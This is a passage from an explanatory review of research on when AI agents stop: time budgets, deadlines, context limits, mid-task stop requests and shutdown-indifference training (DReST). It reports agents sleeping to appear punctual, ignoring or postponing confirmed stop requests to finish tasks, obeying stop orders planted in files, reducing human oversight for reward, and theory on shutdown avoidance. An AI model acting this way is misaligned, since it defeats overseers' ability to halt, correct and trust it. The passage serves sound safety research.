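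The comparison has to stay within tasks because the harder tasks came with longer requests. Pooling all the tasks gives Fable a slope of 0.59, or a run five times longer for a request 16 times longer, but much of that increase comes from tasks that take longer whatever the user asks.

Fable ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, while the two OpenAI models ran in Codex, so the software might have caused the difference. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. The within-task slopes were as follows:

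| Agent | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, and changing the harness moved it by about 0.15. The harness change affected punctuality more than it affected the slope. Astra was on time in 61% of these runs in Codex but 27% in Claude Code, where all its misses were late. The swapped runs also went through a different provider. On the questions, each of Astra's steps then took a median of 25 seconds, a third of a 75-second request.

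### Stopping because the work is finished

Under this instruction, the agent must work for the full period, whereas a deadline would let it finish early. Suppose an agent is told to spend 20 minutes on a science question, but answers correctly after 40 seconds and stops. It has disobeyed the instruction, though it stopped when the task was done, which is what users usually want. *AgentTime* counts this as an early return.

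Many of Fable's misses fit this explanation. It ran over on 79% of each task's shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. Its slope was 0.77 on five benchmarks of open-ended work, such as optimising a program, and only 0.16 on the other thirteen, so it adjusted its run time to the request mainly when the task had no natural end. Even then it left a lot of time unused. On one optimisation task, requests of 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

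A completion rule also explains some of the late runs, since a task may need more than the requested 75 seconds. But Fable also tended to do most of its thinking before checking the clock, and to count the requested time from that first reading. On a chemistry question with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself against the "1.25-minute window you asked for", and answered after 15 minutes. It was trying to follow the instruction and had the right limit and a working clock, but it started counting too late.

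The late runs in the table aren't missed deadlines. An agent told to work for a "full" 20 minutes does better to finish just after the mark than just before it, and most of Astra's misses were small overruns of this kind. The researchers also deliberately made some of the shortest requested times too short for the task. *AgentTime* doesn't test how often these agents would finish *within* 20 minutes when told to.

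In one of the paper's preliminary studies, agents had to rebuild programs from scratch and weren't asked to work for any particular length of time. Sol seemed to stop out of habit, usually after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Claude Opus 5's runtime varied more with the task, with a median of 93 minutes, and it scored 96.8% against Sol's 82.0%. Sol may have stopped with useful work left to do, but a comparison between two different models can't establish that.

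### Filling the time without working

An agent can also stop exactly on time by finishing its work early and keeping the run open until the limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs with usable transcripts. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then issued sleep commands, which make the computer wait. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, and this review may or may not have been useful.

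The share was higher among on-time runs on tasks that involved tools. Of 49 such runs, 14 ended with the agent sleeping and 24 with it rechecking. In the other 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a job the task needed during the last fifth of the run. Sol slept in 3 of 13 comparable runs. Fable had only four, and it was still working near the end of all of them. On one science question, though, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds of a requested 75, then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

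Sleeping may be reasonable when a user requests more time than the task can use, especially if the agent tells the user it is doing so. But because an agent can sleep until the deadline, punctuality is a poor measure of whether it uses its time. A training reward for matching the requested duration would be the same for an agent that slept as for one that worked.

Asking the agents to work longer also rarely improved the result. Each of the three agents scored the same at the longest and shortest requested times on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on only about a quarter. When extra work did help, the gain could be large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

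### Where agents get the time from

As with budgets, an agent can stop on time without a good forecast of how long the task will take, and Astra seems to do so by checking the clock. When a task had no requested duration, all three agents usually overestimated beforehand how long it would take, and Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Lin and colleagues found that models asked partway through a run tended to underestimate how many more tokens it would need.

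Estimates made after the work were much better, but they depended on visible time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished run had taken, on 23 tasks. With the session intact, Sol's answers were off by a typical factor of 1.07. When the researchers instead gave the models a transcript without timestamps or other explicit time cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. The transcript also left out the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing cues may not account for the whole change. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions. Without those, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

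Transcript length can also serve as a rough measure of elapsed time. In a preliminary study with 200 runs in each harness, the number of visible events correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates did slightly worse, at 0.86 and 0.48, so counting events would have ranked the runs by runtime about as well as the agents did.

These experiments test how well time is estimated, not whether agents stop. The researchers didn't remove time cues from runs in progress, so they can't tell how punctual Astra would be without a clock. The clock was also correct in every run, so the results don't show whether Astra kept to the real time or followed the clock regardless of its accuracy.

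Astra still adjusted its runtime to the request instead of repeating one habitual length. On the same task, its runtimes followed requests that differed by a factor of 16, and the harness almost never enforced those requests. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that this ability could come from reinforcement learning environments that emphasise instructions about duration, but they had no access to the models' training and didn't test the idea. Each agent had only one run per task and request, and every run used the same wording.

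### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer covering seven issues, such as salary and start date. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree, and there was no deal if they missed the deadline. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule but had no clock. Accepting an offer ended the negotiation, so acceptance was in effect the stop action.

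Most of the tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

| Limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Seconds, stated once at the start | 4% |
| Seconds, with the remaining time shown at every turn | 32% |
| Five to nine messages | 98–100% |

The model could evidently negotiate under pressure, since five messages were enough to reach a deal when the limit was set in messages, and the timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7. The last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, while their alternatives to a deal were worth 9,000, so running out of time usually meant giving up a good deal. The countdown barely changed the value of the offers, but agents accepted them more readily, with the share of messages leading to agreement rising from 0.6% to 4.5%.

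A limit on messages is easier to follow than a time limit because the agent can count the messages in its history, and a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one. With a time limit, the agent has to estimate how many seconds its words will take and decide whether a longer argument is worth the delay. Sehgal and colleagues therefore use the comparison to rule out a general inability to negotiate, but don't attribute the whole gap to poor tracking of time.

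The agents seemed able to act on the remaining time once they knew it from the countdown. However, a reminder with no number in it led to more deals than the countdown did, with the clearest advantage at the longest deadline. At every turn, including the first, when nearly all the time remained, the researchers told the agents that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. An agent that settles in response to this reminder is following a cue, and would presumably hurry in the same way with an hour left.

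Seeing the time left did matter for some models. In a later batch, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the total time limit at every turn without revealing how much was left. GPT-4.1 closed 40% of deals when it saw the limit once, 47% when the limit was repeated and 68% with a countdown. Reminders of the deadline therefore explain only part of the countdown's effect on that model.

The researchers also told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. GPT-5.1-chat-latest rose from 1.7% when the limit was stated once to 35.7% with this instruction, above the 23.7% it achieved with a countdown in the same batch. The instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with it. So at least one model could manage its time fairly well without a clock, but it did so only when told to.

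These results come from models released in 2025. Only five of the ten configurations improved significantly with a countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without the countdown, so its results provide little information about how it handles time limits. When the limit appeared only once, Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning off and none with it on. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message, which left time for only about two messages.

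### Working out that no time is left

Even when the prompt contains all the relevant times, the agent has to draw the right conclusion from them. Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions in which it could accept a sample, reject it, or continue measuring and adjusting. The prompt listed how long each action would take and the cutoff for starting new work. There was never enough time left to continue, but this wasn't stated directly in the prompt.

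With thinking turned off, the model often chose to continue anyway. Its decisions were worth 0.268 less on average than the best available ones, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns about 1. Continuing when it should have accepted accounted for 0.189 of that loss. With thinking turned on, the total loss fell to 0.057, and the loss from continuing when it should have accepted fell to 0.043. Much of the improvement came from making fewer attempts to continue, partly because the model recognised that no time was left.

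Thinking also uses up the time the model is trying to manage. In a related experiment with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the answers that used more than 400 thinking tokens were the most valuable on average, but none arrived in time. A harness could avoid this trade-off by calculating the remaining time itself and telling the agent when there isn't enough for another action.

### Wrapping up before the context window is full

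An agent can also run out of space in its context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it neared its context limit. The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it misjudged how close it was to the limit, even with plenty of space left. Cognition said that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and was "very precise about these wrong estimates".

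This is a developer's report, without counts or a controlled comparison. Cognition fixed the problem by enabling a context window of one million tokens but capping use at 200,000, and the model went back to working normally. The larger window gave the model no extra usable room, so if the report is right, the early stops depended on the model's estimate of its limit rather than the actual limit.

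The underestimates are puzzling because, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's software automatically gives Sonnet 4.5 the size of the window at the start and the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call. Cognition's account, as Nolan reports it, doesn't explain why the model's estimates were still too low.

Whether an agent should wrap up near the limit depends on the harness. If the run ends when the context window is full, the agent should save its work before then. But many harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary so the agent can continue. Anthropic advised developers to tell Sonnet 4.5 if their harness did this, since the model might otherwise try to wrap up as the limit approached. The model can't determine which kind of harness it is in without being told.

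In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described the same problem, by then known as "context anxiety", in its own long coding runs. Compaction wasn't enough to fix it in Sonnet 4.5, so the developers cleared the window and started a fresh agent, which continued from written notes. They dropped these resets after switching to Claude Opus 4.5, which had "largely removed that behavior". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the behaviour as gone. Neither account reports how often either model showed the behaviour.

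The behaviour still occurs in at least one later model. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic calls these cases rare but again gives no rate. It recommends hiding the count where possible, or otherwise telling the model that it has ample context left and should not stop because of context limits.

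Anthropic's software now sends automatic counts only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the company has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. The documentation doesn't say whether Anthropic left other models out because of early wrap-ups.

The suggested reassurance resembles the urgency reminder in the negotiations. It may change when the agent stops, but it doesn't include how much room is left. If the window were nearly full, the reassurance could still keep the agent working until the harness cut it off. The advice is therefore safe only if the harness makes more room or the remaining space is large.

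Anthropic still shows models a countdown in its task budgets. This is consistent with hiding the context count if the two numbers have different purposes. A task budget is a limit the developer wants the agent to respect, while the space left in the context window may have no bearing on when to stop, because compaction can free up more. A model that slows down or wraps up whenever it sees a falling number would respond well to a task budget but badly to a context count.

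## Do agents stop when told to in the middle of a task?

Unlike the other stopping conditions, a stop request comes from outside the task. A coding agent can tell from the tests that a bug is fixed, and from a counter that its budget is nearly gone, but it can't tell from the bug that the user is about to cancel the job. The request may also contradict the original instruction, as when an agent is told to fix a bug and then told halfway through to stop.

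Ordinary training gives agents little practice with this conflict. If no episode contains a stop request, reward has no direct effect on how the agent responds to one. If someone added stop requests to the bug-fixing episodes but left the reward unchanged, training would favour ignoring them, because an agent that stopped at step 20 with the bug unfixed would earn 0 and one that ignored the request and finished would earn 1. In the closest training method described earlier, Khatri and colleagues tell the model that time is up but still let it finish its answer.

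### Inserting a request into a recorded run

Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, added a stop request and asked a model for the next move. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (bug reports), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). The experiment had 63,000 trials, combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six wordings of the request, ten positions and seven models.

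The agent's instructions identified a trusted operator and explained how to respond to a stop request, including how to have its signature checked. An agent counted as non-compliant if it postponed stopping, refused to stop, or issued another command for the task. The harness blocked those commands, so the test measured only the agent's immediate response.

Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Most of it came from three models:

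| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

How often a model carries on after being told to stop in one source is a poor guide to how often it does so in another. Qwen was thirteen times as likely to carry on in Terminal-Bench as in SWE-bench. The sources also used different reply formats and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

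These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or malformed ones. Agents took the stop action in 96.8% of SWE-bench trials, 90.3% of Terminal-Bench trials and 96.7% of SWE-chat trials. For example, Fable 5 never defied a request on Terminal-Bench, but 6.1% of its replies there registered no decision. An agent that means to stop but gets the format wrong hasn't resisted, though in a real harness it might not have stopped.

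Format errors also inflate some of the non-compliance figures. Qwen's highest non-compliance rate on SWE-chat was 18.2%, for the plain request "Stop now, please." Across all models, 46% of the non-compliant replies to that wording accepted the request without asking for a delay, but then chose the command for postponing.

Other cases are harder to excuse because the agent knew that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the harness had confirmed the signature, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

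Agents may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how much the transcripts looked like evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. Four of the tested models gave no non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, which is some evidence that their good behaviour doesn't depend on an obvious test. But these ratings don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

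### When the agent can't check the sender

Biyani and colleagues had earlier tested the same six wordings of the request on the two benchmarks. The request appeared as text during the run, with no trusted operator, no signature and no way to check one. Agents did not comply in about 12% of replies, and in 77% of those they carried on without registering a refusal or a postponement.

The wording now mattered a great deal. The token-budget warning, which tells the agent that it has used 95% of its budget and must terminate immediately, produced the most non-compliance:

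| Wording | SWE-bench, with signature | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with signature | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-budget warning | 1.5% | 20.6% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Human overseer orders a halt | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The order from a human overseer worked almost as well without the signature. One possible reason is that it can only be read as an order, while a budget warning resembles the routine notices that harnesses show to help agents pace themselves. An agent that has learned to speed up when its budget runs low may respond that way to the first half of the warning, which conflicts with the second half. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and removing the signature protocol changed several things at once.

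Ignoring an unsigned request is not always a mistake, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent could write one. Biyani and colleagues also hid the overseer's order inside files and database results that the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Here the agent should have kept working, and stopping was a premature stop. The table compares this error with non-compliance on the unsigned requests:

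| Model | Ignored or refused unsigned requests, Terminal-Bench | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Gemini did well in the first column, but it also obeyed most of the planted orders. Its behaviour fits a proxy such as "stop whenever a stop order appears" better than the rule "stop when someone with authority says to". Qwen made the opposite error of not stopping when it should have. DeepSeek did fairly well on both measures, so reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other by the same amount, although 32 planted requests per model is a small sample.

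### The reasons agents give

A separate language model sorted the non-compliant replies from the runs with signatures by the reason the agent stated. The main categories were as follows:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
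| The request is a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Most of the suspicion on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of a run to 2.9% in the last, largely because it expressed suspicion less often. On SWE-bench, non-compliance across all models rose from 0.3% to 1.2% over the run, and more agents said they were nearly done. In one case, Kimi confirmed the signature but still put off stopping because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

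Some agents took the request as pressure to finish. After the token-budget warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Even with that wording, this reading appeared in only about 14% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench. Another 24% said the work was nearly finished, and about half gave no reason. The stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

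Non-compliance was lowest on all three sources, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%, when the agent was told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This would be expected if agents that carry on mostly do so to finish the task, since cancellation removes the reason to finish it. The wordings also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### A theoretical reason to expect resistance

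Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a formal argument that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They suppose that an agent learns a goal during training, represented as a reward for each state, and that this goal may differ from the reward the developers used. Training excludes only those goals under which the agent's actions in training would not have been the best ones. The goals that remain form the training-compatible goal set:

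$$G_T = \{\theta : f(s) \text{ is optimal under } \theta \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\}$$

Here θ is a list of rewards, one for each state, f(s) is the trained agent's action in state s, and S_train is the set of states it visited in training. In CoinRun, the game with the misplaced coin, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both belong to the set defined above.

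Suppose that the agent reaches a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state, whose reward the agent receives only once. Carrying on may lead to a state that the agent can revisit, such as a room where it can stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the room forever is worth ten times the room's reward per step, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

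If a goal gives 20 for shutdown and 1 for each step in the room, shutdown is better, because staying earns only 10 in total. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is better, by 200 to 1. The agent visited neither state in training, so both goals are equally compatible with its training. Rewards of 5 and 3 favour staying whichever one is given for shutdown. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore becomes one that favours staying when its rewards are swapped, but the reverse is not true.

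With n rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has n distinct counterparts, so at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is half the goals with one room and 90% with nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the result depends on. The agent learns some goal, and every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the discount factor is high. The agent can't reach any training state from the new state. No reward is negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. If each step has a negative reward, as in the room with four doors, an agent may prefer to end the episode.

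### Comparing the prediction with the measurements

If the theorem applied to current agents, it would predict a non-compliance rate of at least 50%. The highest rate for any model on either benchmark, even without signatures, was Qwen's 47.5%, and with signatures most models were below 2%. These low rates suggest that the theorem's assumptions describe these models badly, though they don't refute the theorem itself. A coding session that includes a stop request is related to at least some of the model's training. The models have presumably learned a lot about following instructions, and the test included an explanation of how to stop.

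In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the weak point is the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Thorstad imagines an agent that comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If training has no bearing on situations the agent hasn't encountered, the agent is no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, even if it has learned not to steal garden snakes. But real models learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. An agent could similarly learn from past situations to honour stop requests in new ones that resemble them.

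This objection seems right for current language models. Krakovna and Kramar themselves call the random choice of goal a simplifying assumption and want later work to examine how likely it is to hold. Thorstad also accepts a weaker worry, that training may include too few stop requests, but points out that the theorem does not support it.

The measurements don't cover the case that matters most to the theory. The theorem is about unintended goals that an agent acquired in training, but ShutdownMod gave agents ordinary tasks. The test also starts when the request to stop arrives, so it can't detect an agent that would try to prevent the request. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) did find that some models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished work, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions reduced or removed the resistance.

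### Training agents to be indifferent to length

If an agent resists being stopped because it prefers longer runs, training could remove that preference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good ten-step run to a bad ten-step run, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

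Two measures capture these aims. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy π leads to a run of length l, Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths:

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

With two possible lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

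$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{E_\pi(C \mid l)}{\max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}(C \mid l)}$$

where C is the value of the coins it collects.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, illustrate both with a small gridworld. The run normally lasts two steps, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. A button adds a third step and lets the agent reach a coin worth 4 instead. Some possible policies compare as follows:

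| Policy | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button and take the 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Press half the time; take the 4 in long runs and the 2 in short ones | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Press half the time; take the 2 either way | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

Ordinary reward favours the first policy. To favour the second, Thornley and colleagues designed the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, without being able to tell one attempt from another. In attempt i, a coin of value c earns

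$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward.

With λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects the best coin for its chosen length (so c/m is 1) earns 1 on its first attempt, whichever length it chooses. On the second attempt, repeating that length earns $0.9^{0.5}$, or about 0.95, while switching earns $0.9^{-0.5}$, or about 1.05. Over 32 attempts, an agent that always presses the button earns about 15.9, and one that presses it at random half the time can expect about 32.7. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but the agent can't do that because it doesn't know what it did last time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy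 that maximises this reward has the highest possible Neutrality and Usefulness.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that learned one gridworld at a time. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures and learned to collect coins about as quickly as agents trained with ordinary reward. The method also tolerated errors in m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 without any correction for the difference in value between the two coins, as long as one was worth at most ten times the other.

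Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones, using the PPO and A2C algorithms:

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents trained with ordinary reward were more useful in their training gridworlds but less useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly between lengths reduced overfitting.

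They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds like the one above. In 1,000 new descriptions with different coin values, the version trained with DReST chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. The version trained with ordinary reward always chose the long run. In another 100 prompts, where the model could raise its expected reward by reducing human oversight, the ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%. Since DReST trains a model to choose at random between two options, a rate near 50% could come from that training rather than from a change in how the model treats oversight.

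A later version of the study, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, includes a better test, in which two larger models could accept lower scores to make a longer run more likely. Suppose a short run would score 10 and a long one 100, and both are equally likely, so the average is 55. Accepting lower scores of 8 and 90 makes the long run 90% likely and raises the average to 81.8. An agent that maximises its expected score accepts this trade, but one that is neutral about length shouldn't, because it would score lower in a run of either length.

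DReST training lowered the average probability of paying to influence a run's length from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both trained models' probabilities are well below one half, so random choice doesn't explain them. In additional prompts, influencing the length was either free or beneficial for runs of either length. Qwen responded roughly as the theory predicts, but Llama still tended not to influence the length, even when doing so was beneficial for runs of either length. Llama may have learned a proxy for neutrality, which is to avoid options that affect when shutdown happens.

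### What indifference costs

Thorstad's main criticism of DReST is that it makes agents worse at their work. In the example above, the neutral agent averages 3 coins when it could have had 4. If the coin in the longer run were worth 1,000, the agent would still take the shorter run half the time, so the loss has no upper limit. Usefulness doesn't measure this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. That person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its choices affect how long it can work.

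Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because collecting the most coins would require a preference for longer runs, which they want to remove. They also say the gridworld agents took little extra effort to train, but this doesn't answer Thorstad, who is concerned about how well the finished agent performs.

The better answer comes from Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. The gridworld agent can choose the length of its run with certainty, while an agent in the real world usually can't. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length satisfies a principle called Neutrality+. It chooses X over Y whenever

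$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

where u(X | l) is the value of option X if the run has length l, and both options allow the same lengths. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the sum. As Cullen and colleagues explain, such an agent behaves roughly as though it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, and works as well as it can in the meantime. It wouldn't toss a coin over whether to abandon a half-finished job.

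The earlier paper by Thornley and colleagues uses the same distinction to answer the worry that an agent that picks lengths at random would also resist shutdown at random. An agent that is content to choose randomly between two lengths would have no reason to give anything up to change the odds, and resisting shutdown usually means giving something up. This weakens Thorstad's objection but doesn't remove it. An agent that won't give anything up to keep itself running will also neglect worthwhile precautions, such as repairing a fault that is about to cut its work short. Nobody has yet measured how much harm this does outside small experiments.

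Thorstad also questions whether the remedy is needed. An earlier theorem by Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, agents that prefer to keep running will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns from being asked to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. This is plausible for an agent with roughly the right values. But Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents whose values have gone wrong, and those agents may understand the request without caring about it.

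### Why indifference is not obedience

A stop rule makes the length of a run depend on a condition, such as a request or a finished task. DReST rewards the agent for varying the length without any such condition, so even a perfectly neutral agent wouldn't have learned a stop rule. If the user of the gridworld agent wanted it to stop after two steps, a perfectly neutral agent would still press the button half the time and run past two steps.

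The DReST agents also never had to stop themselves. The gridworld ended each run when the time was up, and the language models only picked from a list of options. In ShutdownMod, the run ends only if the agent takes the stop action. An agent with no preference between stopping now and carrying on has no reason to refuse a request to stop, but no reason to obey it either. As Thorstad presents it, Thornley's statement of the problem separately requires that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and that it not try to prevent or cause the press. Neutrality addresses the second requirement, but the first needs either a harness that can end the run by force or training that rewards the agent for stopping on request.

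Neutrality may not address the main cause of non-compliance in ShutdownMod. Few of the agents' stated reasons concerned staying switched on. Agents more often said they doubted the request or wanted to finish the task, neither of which requires a preference for longer runs. An agent that wants to submit a finished patch before it stops would need to learn that a genuine request overrides the task.

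## How can one test whether a stop rule has been learned?

The coding agent from the opening example submits by step 45 when the harness limits runs to 50 steps. At least five explanations fit this behavior. An experimenter can distinguish between most of them by changing one feature of the set-up at a time and recording when the agent submits.

### Predictions for the coding agent

Most bugs make poor tests. If a bug takes 30 steps to fix, nearly every explanation predicts that the agent will submit at about step 30. Suppose the team instead picks a bug that takes 150 steps of steady work and allows a partial fix to be submitted at any time. The table shows the step at which each kind of agent would submit. The numbers are illustrative and assume that an agent that takes account of a limit leaves a tenth of it unused.

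| What changes | Respects the cap | Habit of length | Obeys the counter | Stops when the work looks finished | Learned nothing about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (enforced limit of 50) | 45 | 40 | 45 | cut off at 50 | cut off at 50 |
| No enforcement | 45 | 40 | 45 | 150 | 150 |
| Stated limit of 20 | 18 | 40 | 18 | 150 | 150 |
| Stated limit of 100 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| No counter | 45 | 40 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
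| Counter in a new format ("76% left") | 45 | 40 | 45 or 150 | 150 | 150 |
| False counter (adds two per step) | 45 | 40 | 23 | 150 | 150 |
| Bug that takes 10 steps | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bug with no possible fix | 45 | 40 | 45 | never | never |
| Agent takes over at step 60 | 60 | unclear | 60 | 150 | 150 |

From the second row on, the cap is not enforced, because enforcing it would hide any stop after step 50. A much later safety limit, say at step 300, ends runs that would otherwise never finish.

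Lowering the stated limit is the most useful single change because it separates agents that take account of the limit from those that don't, while keeping the run within lengths the agent has seen in training. Raising the limit to 100 can test the same thing, but an agent may fail that test either because it ignored the new limit or because it couldn't handle a history longer than those it was trained on.

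Removing enforcement shows how long an agent would keep going, but not whether it stops because of the cap or because it is used to running for a certain length. The predictions of 45 and 40 steps are too close to tell apart, given how much real runs vary. The 10-step bug reveals whether the agent is stopping out of habit, and the impossible bug reveals whether it waits for the work to look finished. An agent may also rightly give up on the impossible bug and report failure, so the experimenter has to read the final message as well as count the steps.

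The last row tests behavior beyond the cap. The agent receives a recorded run that has already reached step 60, although the cap is 50, and should submit immediately. If the agent has only learned a habit of submitting around step 40, it is unclear what it would do, because training never reached step 60.

The last two columns have the same predictions in every row, although they represent different explanations of where the behaviour came from. To tell these explanations apart, the team can run the same tests on the model from before training. If the earlier model submits at the same steps, the model learned nothing about stopping from this training.

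The table also treats "steps" as one quantity, although history length and elapsed time rise with the step count. *Timely Machine* (2026) separates steps from time by assigning arbitrary delays to actions in text-based games. For the coding agent, the harness could pad the tool results so that 25 steps produce as much text as 50 normally do. An agent that then submits around step 23 is tracking the length of its history.

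### When a false counter is informative

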